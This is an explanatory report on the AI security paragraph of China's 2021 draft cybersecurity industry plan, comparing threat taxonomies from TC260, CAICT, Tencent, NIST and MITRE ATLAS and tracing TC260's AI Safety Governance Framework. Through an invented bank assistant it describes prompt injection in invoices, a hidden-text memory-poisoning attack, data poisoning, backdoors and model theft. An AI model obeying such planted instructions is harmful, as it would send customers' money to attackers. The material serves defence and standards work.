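# AI security in China's 2021 cybersecurity industry plan: threat categories, threat models, evaluation standards, attack-and-defence platforms and ranges

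## What the plan asks for, and the background needed to read it

In July 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft industrial policy, the *Three-Year Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of the Cybersecurity Industry*. It covers 2021 to 2023 and deals mostly with network defences, cloud services, investment funds and the training of engineers. In one short paragraph on AI security, MIIT asked the industry to categorise the threats to AI systems, model those threats, write standards for testing AI systems, and build platforms and test grounds where people could attack and defend them.

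### A draft with no known final version

MIIT's Cybersecurity Administration, which wrote the draft, posted it on 12 July 2021 and closed the comment period four days later. The draft was mainly about the size of the cybersecurity industry and what it could supply. MIIT wanted the sector to pass 250 billion yuan (about 38.5 billion US dollars) by 2023, growing by more than 15 per cent a year. This target continued the existing trend. Ma (2020), in *Cybersecurity, US$26b market by year-end*, reported a forecast of just over 170 billion yuan for 2020, twice the figure for 2015. Doubling in five years works out at about 15 per cent a year, and three more years at that rate would bring the sector to almost 260 billion yuan.

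The draft also set a target for demand, under which telecommunications and other key industries would invest a tenth as much in cybersecurity as in digital systems. The South China Morning Post's *China drafts three-year plan to boost its cybersecurity industry* described this as a mandate, which seems too strong for an objective in a draft.

It is unclear whether the plan ever took effect, because searches in Chinese and English turn up only the draft. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, still presents MIIT's text as a draft. So did 观研报告网 (2023), a Chinese seller of market reports and a weak source, more than two years after the comment period closed. Shanghai, by contrast, formally issued its own cybersecurity industry plan for the same three years on 16 December 2021 (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy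 and Informatization, *上海市建设网络安全产业创新高地行动计划（2021-2023年）*, 2021). MIIT may still have adopted the national plan, since a ministry can adopt a document without posting it. But the AI paragraph is best read as a statement of what the bureau wanted in mid-2021, not as a binding order.

Six months later, on 7 January 2022, MIIT and eleven other bodies, including the central bank, opened a competition for pilot projects in nine fields, one of which was AI security. Their notice, *关于开展网络安全技术应用试点示范工作的通知* (2022), opens with the same aim of "high-quality development" as the three-year plan, but it cites two laws and a regulation as its basis and does not mention the plan. Applicants could enter only finished systems, and each provincial authority could normally put forward no more than five projects across all nine fields.

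Four bodies do much of the work in this area:

- MIIT regulates and promotes industry, including telecommunications; China Daily's *Cyber, data security top focus to safeguard infra, supply chains* (2023) calls it the country's top industry regulator.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees online content and data, and when the draft plan came out it had just proposed security reviews for data-rich technology companies that want to list their shares abroad, as Al Bawaba's *China Issues Draft for 3 Year Cyber-Security Industry Plan* (2021) noted.
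- TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts national security standards, and under an earlier name it had already published the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019).
- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute that works closely with MIIT: its security institute led the writing of a framework for AI security, by Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020), *人工智能安全框架（2020年）*, under the guidance of the same bureau that drafted the plan seven months later.

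### The AI paragraph, task by task

The paragraph stands in a box of technology projects, beside entries on 5G, cloud computing and data, and it is the shortest of the four. Under 5G and cloud MIIT named products for companies to install. Under AI it asked mostly for things that have to exist before anyone can sell a product with confidence. The tasks, in the order of the English translation, are these:

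1. A "threat categorization system". A threat here is a way in which someone or something could deliberately make an AI system fail or leak, and the task is to list such ways and sort them into kinds.
2. Threat models for the life cycle of AI systems. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. (The translation has "confront the life cycle", which is odd English; the sense is surely that the models should cover every stage.)
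3. A "standard system" for security "detection and evaluation", meaning a family of documents that fix how a laboratory tests an AI system and how it reports the result.
4. Study of "interpretability and privacy". Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. Privacy concerns what the system gives away about the people in its data.
5. Breakthroughs in techniques for attacking and defending AI models.
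6. Automatic attack-and-defence platforms: software that runs attacks against an AI system, applies defences and scores both.
7. AI security ranges, which are isolated replicas of a working environment where people attack and defend AI systems as a whole. The name comes from the cyber range, the same thing for ordinary computer networks, which MIIT also wanted more of.

The paragraph sets no budget, no measure of success and no deadline other than the plan's own end in 2023, and it doesn't say who should do any of the seven tasks. Other Chinese documents of the same year are far more specific. The government's working group on the industrial internet, 工业互联网专项工作组 (2021), set out its work plan as a table with columns for the year's target, the completion date and the department in charge; the first row calls for three to five model 5G factories by December 2021. The Ministry of Science and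 Technology's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), a call for research proposals on cyberspace security, provided for 15 projects and 255 million yuan, limited each project to three years and required applicants to meet stated assessment targets. The comparison is a little unfair, because work plans and funding calls exist to settle such details and industry plans often leave them for later. Still, there is no final text and no follow-up document that takes over the seven tasks by name, so nobody can say whether a particular body met or missed them, and one can only look at what China has since produced under each heading.

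### A bank's assistant, and the terms it needs

In an invented example used below, a Chinese bank puts an assistant into its phone app. Customers can send it documents, such as payslips, contracts or a supplier's invoice, and ask it to act on them. The assistant can also call the bank's payment tools. Finance is a natural setting for the example. The organisers of the 2022 pilots listed it among the typical settings for AI security, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), the guide to a student contest, lists it first among the sectors where AI systems are becoming targets.

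Suppose a shop owner photographs an invoice and types "pay this". The bank's software turns the photograph into text, then joins the bank's standing instructions, the owner's message and the invoice text into one long input. A language model writes a continuation of this input, which may be an answer to the owner or a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool, for example to transfer a given sum to a given account. If it requests a transfer, ordinary software checks that the sum is under the bank's limit, sends the payment and passes the result back to the model, which writes a confirmation for the owner. A system that plans and carries out tasks with tools in this way is called an agent.

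The assistant is vulnerable because the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's request and a stranger's invoice as one stream of text. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay another account, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The model is a mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), that turns an input *x* into an output *y* using a very large number of adjustable weights *w*. During training, a computer changes *w* in small steps to bring the outputs on a large set of examples closer to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed while the model processes new inputs, a stage called inference. An attacker can therefore tamper with *w*, for instance by corrupting the training examples, or leave *w* unchanged and look for an *x* that produces a wrong output. Huawei's white paper *AI安全白皮书* gives an example of each, mixing in malicious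 data during training and adding a little noise to an input during inference. Huawei attributes such weaknesses to the systems' complexity and lack of interpretability, and this link may be why MIIT included interpretability in a paragraph about security.

What an attacker can do depends on how much of this they can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate which small change to *x* will push *y* furthest. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, as any customer of the bank can. This is a weaker position, but it gives the bank only limited protection. According to Huawei, attacks carry over readily from one machine-learning model to another, so an attacker can develop an attack on their own model and then use it against the bank's.

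The life cycle of such a system runs through design, data collection, training, testing, deployment, use, updating and retirement. In the bank's case, someone decides at the design stage that the assistant may send payments. An outside developer probably collects the data and trains the model. The bank then tests the assistant, connects it to real accounts, runs it, and later updates its weights or rulebook. When the bank retires the assistant, it has to decide what to do with the stored documents and payment credentials. Threat models need to cover the whole life cycle because different people can have access to the system at each stage, and a bank that examines only the finished product may never find out what happened in the developer's data store. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which it issued with the Cyberspace Administration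 and two other bodies, still include the AI life cycle as a subject for standards, along with the training, inference and deployment of large models.

### What "AI security" can mean

In all these documents, "security" translates the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both security (protection against attackers) and safety (protection against harm from any cause). The translator of the 2024 guidelines says in a note that they chose between "safety", "security" and both at their discretion. The translation of the 2021 draft plan also varies, rendering one compound of *anquan* as "native security" and another in the same sentence as "endogenous security and safety".

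If the bank's assistant overpays because it misread a smudged 1 as a 7, that is a safety failure, with no attacker involved, whereas overpaying because somebody doctored the invoice is a security failure. The loss may be the same, but the tests are different. The bank can test for misreadings by running a sample of ordinary invoices and counting the errors, but to test for fraud, someone has to act as the attacker and try to fool the assistant with doctored invoices.

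In the AI paragraph, *anquan* appears with the words threat, attack and defence, so security is the better reading there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because interpretability is useful even without an attacker, and the annex to the 2022 pilot notice, *网络安全技术应用试点示范重点方向*, puts both fairness and robustness tests under AI security.

A second confusion, which has caused more trouble, is that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other things. Ji's Zhejiang University course slides, *人工智能安全*, include examples of both. Small changes to a stop sign can lead a self-driving car to mistake it for a green light, and machine learning can detect fraudulent phone calls with up to 90 per cent accuracy. MIIT asked for both kinds of security in its 2021 draft plan. The AI paragraph covers attacks on AI systems, while other parts of the plan call for more AI in network-monitoring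 products and in the defences of energy, finance and other key industries.

Officials did not always distinguish protecting AI from using AI for security. The 2022 annex lists three priorities for AI security, and only one of them, a set of shared data, test sets and evaluation tools, concerns the protection of AI. The other two are AI that defends backbone networks and AI that catches payment fraud and phishing. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市2022年网络安全产业创新攻关目录* (2022), a catalogue of technologies that the city wanted companies to develop, likewise used the term mostly for software that detects attacks on networks. A count of Chinese "AI security" projects from that year will therefore include many fraud filters. Later documents make the distinction more clearly. In the annex of the same title for a later pilot round, *网络安全技术应用试点示范重点方向*, the AI entry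 no longer includes the network-defence and anti-fraud items. Shanghai's call for entries for 2026, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2026年网络安全产业创新攻关目录成果征集工作的通知* (2026), lists "AI empowering security" and the protection of AI and agents as separate items. Some overlap will always remain, because a bank's fraud filter is itself an AI system, and a thief who works out which transfers it lets through is attacking it.

### The reasoning the paragraph implies

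MIIT listed tasks but gave no argument for them. The argument reconstructed below consists of four claims that would all have to be true for the tasks to make AI systems more secure in real use.

1. People can list the threats to AI systems.
2. Analysts can turn each threat on the list into a precise threat model.
3. Standard tests can measure how well a system resists the attacker whom the threat model describes.
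4. Results from platforms and ranges carry over to real use.

The tasks run from threat categories to threat models, evaluation standards and then testing platforms and ranges, an order that fits an argument better than a list of separate items. MIIT also gave a purpose for ordinary cyber ranges, which is to improve the testing and verification of security products. Verification on a replica is useful only if the buyer can learn something about the original from it. Still, this interpretation may read too much into two sentences, and the paragraph may be just a list, like its neighbours on 5G and cloud.

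The bank example shows how the four claims fit together. Somebody lists "hostile instructions in a document" as a threat. An analyst makes it precise: the attacker is a supplier who can put any text into an invoice, has only black-box access, can make a hundred attempts and wants one payment to his own account. A laboratory then feeds the assistant a thousand such invoices, and twelve of them produce the payment. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is 1.2 per cent. If each attempt is independent, a supplier with a hundred tries gets at least one payment with probability 1 − 0.988<sup>100</sup>, or about 70 per cent. The test result means very little until someone has specified how many attempts the attacker can make, so the third claim depends heavily on the second. The 70 per cent also holds only for the assistant that the laboratory tested. The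 bank may change the model next month, and real suppliers may write better invoices.

Each claim can also be doubted on its own. MIIT drafted the paragraph more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when the standard examples of attacks on AI were doctored images. The 2026 student contest guide names prompt injection alongside older threats such as the poisoning of training data. A list from 2021 could easily have omitted prompt injection, and an assistant can pass every test for the listed threats and still be vulnerable to an unlisted one. On testing, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) finds that AI security is harder to test and evaluate than conventional network and data security, and that its defences are still exploratory. CAICT is close to MIIT and published the report four and a half years after the draft, so this finding is hard to attribute to hostility or to the field being new.

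The dependence is mutual. If the people on a range are free to attack the bank's assistant however they like, they may find a threat that no one has listed, which can then be added. The first claim may therefore need only a list that people correct faster than attackers can exploit its gaps, rather than a complete one.

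## Sorting attacks by the stage of an AI system's life

The "threat categorization system" in MIIT's paragraph is a taxonomy, a list of attacks sorted into classes by a stated rule. By July 2021, TC260 and CAICT had each already published one, the internet company Tencent had probably published a third, and groups abroad were working on others. The lists contain many of the same attacks but sort them quite differently, which affects how a bank could use them.

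### How to build a threat taxonomy

Anyone building a taxonomy of attacks has to choose which property to sort them by. One option is the life-cycle stage, meaning whether the attack happens while the developer collects data, trains the model or runs it. Another is the asset under attack, such as the data, the weights or the surrounding software. A third is the attacker's goal, which security specialists usually describe as a breach of confidentiality (learning something secret), integrity (making the system do the wrong thing) or availability (stopping it from working). A fourth is the access an attacker needs, which ranges from control of the training data to an ordinary customer account.

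The builder then collects attacks from research papers, incident reports and staged exercises, and the mix of sources affects the result. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) lists 93 threats, of which 55 come from peer-reviewed papers, 26 from incidents in ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American research organisation MITRE maintains) and 12 from the AI Incident Database. Nearly three-fifths of the list therefore comes from academic work, whether or not criminals use those attacks. China's early lists probably also draw mostly on academic work. When Wei and colleagues counted papers on AI security for CAICT's framework in November 2020, they found 17,370 on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), 13,100 on data poisoning and 9,800 on backdoors.

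The classes in a finished taxonomy should not overlap, so that two analysts put the same attack in the same class. Together they should cover every attack, and each should point to a defence, or at least to somebody who could provide one. Linking threats to defences also helps with setting priorities. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matched threats to security controls phase by phase, then used a weighted sum of the threats to work out which controls might reduce risk the most. It is hard to meet all three requirements at once. For example, adding a class called "other" makes a taxonomy complete, but nobody can plan a defence against that class.

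### The main attacks

An attack can begin before the bank's developer has written any code, because developers usually download free software libraries and models that other people have trained. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with one of these parts and waits for a developer to install it. *AISecMatrix*, the Tencent taxonomy by Wu, Fan and colleagues, explains how this works with model files. A common file format can store commands as well as weights, and the computer runs the commands when someone opens the file. In the paper's example, opening an altered file starts the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for a program that steals data. The model still works normally, so the developer has no reason to be suspicious. MITRE (2024) reported a more harmful case, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid malware inside ResNet18, a free image-recognition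 model, and the malware launched ransomware automatically.

Chinese companies were early to look for weaknesses of this kind. According to Wei and colleagues, the security company 360 had found 24 of the 37 publicly listed vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, by November 2020. In their table of eight active research topics in AI security, they credit the search for such weaknesses to China and the other seven topics to the United States.

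Data poisoning takes place when the developer collects or prepares training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that training moves the weights in the direction the attacker wants. A small share of the data can be enough. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that poisoned 1 per cent of the training data, without knowledge of the model's weights, and succeeded half the time in making the model misclassify a particular image. Other attackers poison data to make the model worse at everything.

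Poisoning attacks are older than modern AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first ones to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. TC260 notes that poisoning works best on systems that keep learning from new data, because the attacker needs access to that data. For example, if a bank's fraud filter retrains on recent transfers, a thief could make many small, odd-looking payments between his own accounts, which nobody disputes, until the filter treats the pattern as normal.

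A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Usually, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen category. The model learns its proper task but also learns to assign marked images to that category. It still passes ordinary tests because the test images don't carry the mark. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only attack in the research literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and then show it to the model.

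Attackers can plant backdoors in other ways. A company that rents out computers for training can alter the customer's data during the job, and at a Chinese security conference in 2020 Tencent demonstrated a backdoor made directly from a model file. Wei and colleagues describe one way to search for backdoors. For each category, the defender calculates the smallest change that would make the model assign other inputs to it. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computing, and it works badly if the trigger is large or the backdoor has several target categories.

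After a model is deployed, an attacker who breaks into the machine running it can change the weights directly. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping 13 bits out of 93 million reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 70 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. This is quicker than poisoning but requires much deeper access.

Evasion attacks happen while a model is in use and don't change its weights. The attacker alters an input so that the model errs, often by adding noise too faint for people to see. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, noise calculated on one model for a photograph of a computer and keyboard also caused five other models to answer "bed". Attacks are slower when the attacker has no suitable model of their own and can only query the target. Fooling a face-comparison system typically takes thousands of queries, which the operator can easily notice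 and block. Researchers were trying to reduce this to fewer than a hundred.

Physical evasion is harder because the attacker can't edit the camera's image and has to change the object in front of it. Researchers have fooled face recognition with patterned stickers on glasses frames, a concern for banks whose customers log in with their faces. The attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model, then prints it. Because printing shifts the colours, the attacker uses only those the printer can reproduce. The pattern is also optimised over many simulated views to allow for changes in light, angle and distance. Even so, Wu and colleagues say the effect in the physical world is usually limited.

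An attacker may also try to steal the model itself. In model extraction, he sends it many inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to train a copy. TC260 points out that if the model is stored on customers' phones, he can recover the file by ordinary reverse engineering. Wu and colleagues report that researchers cheaply copied models from well-known platforms by using techniques from evasion attacks to reduce the number of queries. They advise operators to limit queries and return only the final result. Besides causing a commercial loss, the theft gives the attacker white-box access to a close copy, which he can use to develop evasion attacks at leisure.

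Other attacks extract information about the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted on loans, an employer who learned that a job applicant's record was in the training set would also learn that the applicant had defaulted. Property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole, and reconstruction recovers the records themselves.

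Federated learning is meant to protect privacy by letting several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. They instead send a central server their proposed changes to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues show that the server can still reconstruct recognisable training images from those changes. In 2020, Wei and colleagues found that few techniques for membership inference, reconstruction or model stealing were publicly available, and that detecting them had therefore attracted little research.

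Prompt injection, the attack in the doctored invoice, can be direct, where the attacker types the hostile instructions himself, or indirect, where he puts them in something the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two separately, which makes sense for defenders. A bank can suspend a customer who types hostile prompts, but in an indirect attack the customer is the victim.

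### What the choice of axis changes

TC260's 2019 list is the shortest of the five. It has four methods of attack: adversarial examples, data poisoning, model stealing and "AI system attacks", a near catch-all class that covers attacks on the supporting software and hardware. TC260 states which stages each attack affects and whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The list is quick to read, but its classes overlap. TC260 first describes evasion as a use of adversarial examples, then lists it beside them and assigns it to different stages. Backdoors have no separate entry, though TC260's definition of poisoning, which includes errors "under certain conditions", could cover them.

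In CAICT's framework, Wei and colleagues organised risks mainly by life-cycle stage. They took eight stages from an International Organization for Standardization project, running from the first idea to retirement, and mapped the risks at each. The map includes dangers that a list of attacks would miss, such as personal data leaking when someone retires a system without destroying it completely. However, it barely separates attacks, because Wei and colleagues put eight of them, including adversarial examples, backdoors, model stealing and membership inference, into the single stage of operation and monitoring. They placed backdoors at the stage where the trigger takes effect, but a developer who wants to keep backdoors out has to look at the data and training.

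Wei and colleagues partly made up for this with a second axis, the component to protect: the business application, the algorithm, the training data or the software platform. Each component has its own defences, from limits on queries to checks on model files. This is the most useful part of the framework for a bank, although they conceded that existing techniques could support only the lowest two of their five proposed levels of protection.

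Wu and colleagues wrote their attack matrix from the attacker's point of view. It describes an incident from June 2020, so it dates from about the same time as CAICT's framework or a little later. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. It covers, in order, the supporting software and hardware, data, training, deployment and use, and gives a worked example and a defence tip for most attacks. According to BestHub's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, a repost of what seems to be Tencent's launch announcement, they also graded attacks as well established, under research or only potential.

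Wu and colleagues sorted attacks by a mix of stage, asset and outcome, so some entries appear more than once. The 13-bit experiment appears under both hardware backdoors and deployment, and malicious model files appear in three places. For the same reason, the final group, misjudgement and information leakage, contains the results of attacks rather than attacks themselves.

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack separately by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack also has an identification number, which can appear under more than one goal. Prompt injection, number 018, is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because a hostile instruction can serve any of these goals. The overlap causes few problems because the classes are labels, and an attack can have several.

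NIST's taxonomy is harder to use as a checklist, and it has gaps. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. This excludes attacks that a bank would still have to deal with, such as the June 2020 incident in which intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on machine-learning servers whose owners had exposed the control panel to the internet. The section on agent security takes up less than one page of a document of more than a hundred. NIST does not appear to have replaced this 2025 edition, since the OECD's catalogue entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), updated in May 2026, still describes it.

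MITRE's ATLAS (*Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*) sorts attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at each step. In reconnaissance, for instance, the attacker gathers information to plan later steps. ATLAS lists techniques for achieving each tactic, so a single theft appears as a chain of techniques, which the defender can try to break at any point. The tactic does not show which of the bank's teams should act.

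ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence for them. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades help offset the bias towards academic attacks, because a bank with a small budget, for example, can start with the techniques that attackers have already used.

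### A document that takes effect weeks later

Suppose a supplier sends the shop owner a contract with a notice hidden in white text on a white background, stating that payments to this supplier now go to a different account. The owner uploads the contract and asks the bank's assistant for a summary. The assistant summarises it and saves a note about the new account in its memory for later use. Five weeks later, the owner types "pay this month's fee". The assistant consults its note and sends the money to the wrong account. The supplier never had direct access to the bank's systems, and the model's weights did not change.

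| Taxonomy | Nearest entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, 2019 | Data poisoning | Poorly: the entry concerns training data, and the contract never enters training |
| Wei and colleagues, 2020 | Operation and monitoring stage | Right stage for the payment, but no entry for instructions in text |
| Wu and colleagues, about 2020 | Data poisoning or digital evasion | Poorly: one happens before training, the other adds noise to an input |
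| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection | Well, though the index has no separate entry for instructions that wait in memory |
| MITRE, October 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Very well: the entry covers both the method and the place |

This case doesn't fit a taxonomy that allows only one stage per attack. When the contract arrives, the attack is on data, because hostile material enters a store that the assistant will later consult. While the note sits in memory, the attack belongs to the deployment stage, because the note works like a setting of the running system. When the money leaves, the attack is on a system in use. The case also resembles a backdoor, because the behaviour stays hidden until something triggers it, but here an innocent customer supplies the trigger and no one has tampered with the training.

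All three answers are right, and each suggests a different defence, so an analyst who files the case only under "use" might miss the other two. At upload, the bank can remove text that a human reader couldn't see. In storage, it can record where each note came from and forbid the assistant to treat a stranger's words as instructions. At payment, it can ask the owner to confirm any account he hasn't paid before. The last measure would probably stop this theft, but not a hidden instruction to reveal the owner's balance.

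A simple fix is to record two stages for every attack, the one at which the attacker gets in and the one at which the damage occurs. Backdoors made this necessary long before agents became a concern, as CAICT's map shows. With agents, the gap between entry and damage becomes routine, because an agent with memory regularly stores material from one task and uses it in another.

### Can people list the threats?

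Three early lists, TC260's attack methods, CAICT's risk map and Tencent's matrix, all omit prompt injection. American work from the time was no better. NIST's first draft, from October 2019, covered only two phases, training and testing, according to its abstract on the AI Standards Hub. NIST did not replace the draft until March 2023, according to the notice on the withdrawn draft (NIST, 2019).

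Newer lists have gaps too. ATLAS did not cover several of the 93 threats, including forms of model stealing. The 93 were extracted from more than 300 papers using ChatGPT-4o, so some of the gaps may reflect how the software divided and named the threats, but others are probably real.

Agents make the problem worse by giving attackers more targets. Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS and sells protection for agents, lists these targets as the tools agents use, the credentials they hold, the data they consume and produce, and the decisions they make while running. Many of these are hard to place in a list sorted by stage, because an agent may collect data, change its own settings and act on the world within a minute.

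There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any list of attacks can be complete. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a system is secure under stated conditions, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Defenders therefore mostly have to work from known attacks, which makes the list more important than in some other branches of security, even though nobody can show that it is complete.

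An incomplete list is easier to defend when people correct it quickly, as MITRE does with ATLAS. Version 5.0.0, from October 2025, had 66 techniques. Version 5.1.0, released a month later, had 84, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. Another version in February 2026 added more on agents. Cunningham (2026) of MITRE notes that by May 2026 users could also filter the techniques by maturity.

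Frequent revision creates problems for anyone who writes tests. A certificate based on the October version of ATLAS does not cover the techniques that MITRE added in November. The classes can change too. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into two, according to its *Updates* (2026), and anyone who had counted incidents under the old heading had to sort them again. A test report should therefore state which version of the list was used.

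An incomplete list can also help against attacks it omits, because different attacks often share steps. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks without constant human oversight. The team matched the events to entries in ATLAS, drew their sequence and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of those may let the bank stop an attack that is otherwise new.

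A list of the kinds of access an attacker can have is also much shorter and more stable than a list of attacks. For predictive systems, such as a fraud filter, Vassilev and colleagues need only six capabilities, including control of the training data, the model, the source code and the input. Prompt injection was new to the makers of the early Chinese lists, but they already knew that an attacker might control the input. An engineer in 2021 could have asked what would happen if a stranger wrote part of the text that a model reads, but the question would not have led to a test. TC260's entry for adversarial examples concerns subtle interference with an input, so a laboratory that followed it would have added faint noise to an invoice and would not have thought of writing "pay this account instead" on it.

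The first claim in MIIT's implied argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. People can list known attacks and the kinds of access that make attacks possible, and revise the list as new attacks appear, but they cannot give a laboratory a final list to test against. Maintaining the list is so as important as the original sorting, and MIIT's paragraph does not mention it. TC260 and CAICT published their early lists as reports for a particular year. Among Chinese companies, the security vendor NSFOCUS (2026) has maintained a list. It introduced a threat matrix for large language models in 2024, with layers of security on one axis and life-cycle stages on the other, and expanded it in January 2026 as the use of agents grew. The official counterpart is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers accidents and misuse as well as attacks.

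## From attacks to risks: China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's 2019 list consisted of attack methods. The committee has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework lists risks, many of which involve no attacker, so it is more useful to a regulator than the 2019 list but less useful to a laboratory that has to test the bank's assistant.

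### Threats and risks

A threat involves an attacker, while a risk is a possible harm from any cause, which people weigh by its likelihood and severity. The smudged invoice is therefore only a risk, but the doctored one is also a threat.

A bank can compare the two risks by estimating the expected loss from each. This is the number of occasions, times the chance of failure on each occasion, times the cost of a failure. Suppose the assistant reads a million genuine invoices a month and misreads one in 10,000, losing 500 yuan each time. The expected loss is 50,000 yuan. If ten doctored invoices also arrive, 1.2 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs 20,000 yuan, the expected loss from them is 2,400 yuan. Misreading therefore looks about twenty times as serious.

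The comparison can easily change, though, because criminals, unlike smudges, react to what the bank does. Next month's smudges will be much like this month's, but if word of the trick spreads and 10,000 doctored invoices arrive, the expected loss from fraud rises to 2.4 million yuan, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A list that ranks attacks and defects together therefore depends partly on a guess about what people will do.

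### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The framework had two main classes of risk: inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises the inherent risks as ranging from poor interpretability and bias to tampering, adversarial attacks and supply chains. The application risks covered harm to networks, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. Attacks were therefore already only one kind of risk among several. CAICT's 2020 risk map had also included dangers without an attacker.

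Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, kept the structure but divided the risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, saw a shift from a static list to a method for governing the whole life cycle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noticed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI.

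In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 2.0 added principles for trustworthy AI and derivative risks, meaning wider effects on matters such as employment and ethics. Some of this was probably regrouping, because version 1.0 already included ethical risks among its application risks. Wen sees the move from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks as the main reason for the changes in version 3.0.

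TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technical support centre among the bodies that drafted it under the Administration's guidance. Research institutes and companies also took part.

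The framework is non-binding guidance, as Mark (2024) said of 1.0 in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* and Wen said of 3.0. Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A bank that departs from 3.0 doesn't break the law by doing so, but it may have to explain why to an inspector. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. The framework's non-binding status may also explain why it is updated so quickly, since a committee can rewrite guidance in a year, which would be hard to do with a statute.

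### What version 3.0 lists

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) matches the three classes of risk to three ways of looking at AI. As a product of information technology, AI has defects and weaknesses, which are the inherent risks. As a tool, it is open to misuse and abuse, which are the application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are the derivative risks. The English table of contents uses "secondary" for this class in one heading and "derivative" in another. A day after the release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

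The branches that matter most for the security of AI are these:

| Class | Branch | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Model | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Inherent | Algorithm | Poor interpretability; bias; weak robustness |
| Inherent | Data | Unsuitable training content; unclear sources; poor labelling; poisoning; improper handling; false personal information; flawed synthetic data |
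| Inherent | Computing and components | Weak computing infrastructure; weak components; interrupted supply |
| Application | Agents | Identity and permissions; planning; tool calls; memory |
| Application | Embodied AI | Perception; physical action; dealings with people; group coordination |
| Application | Effects on cybersecurity | Spread of attack skills; lagging defences; attacks that agents start themselves |

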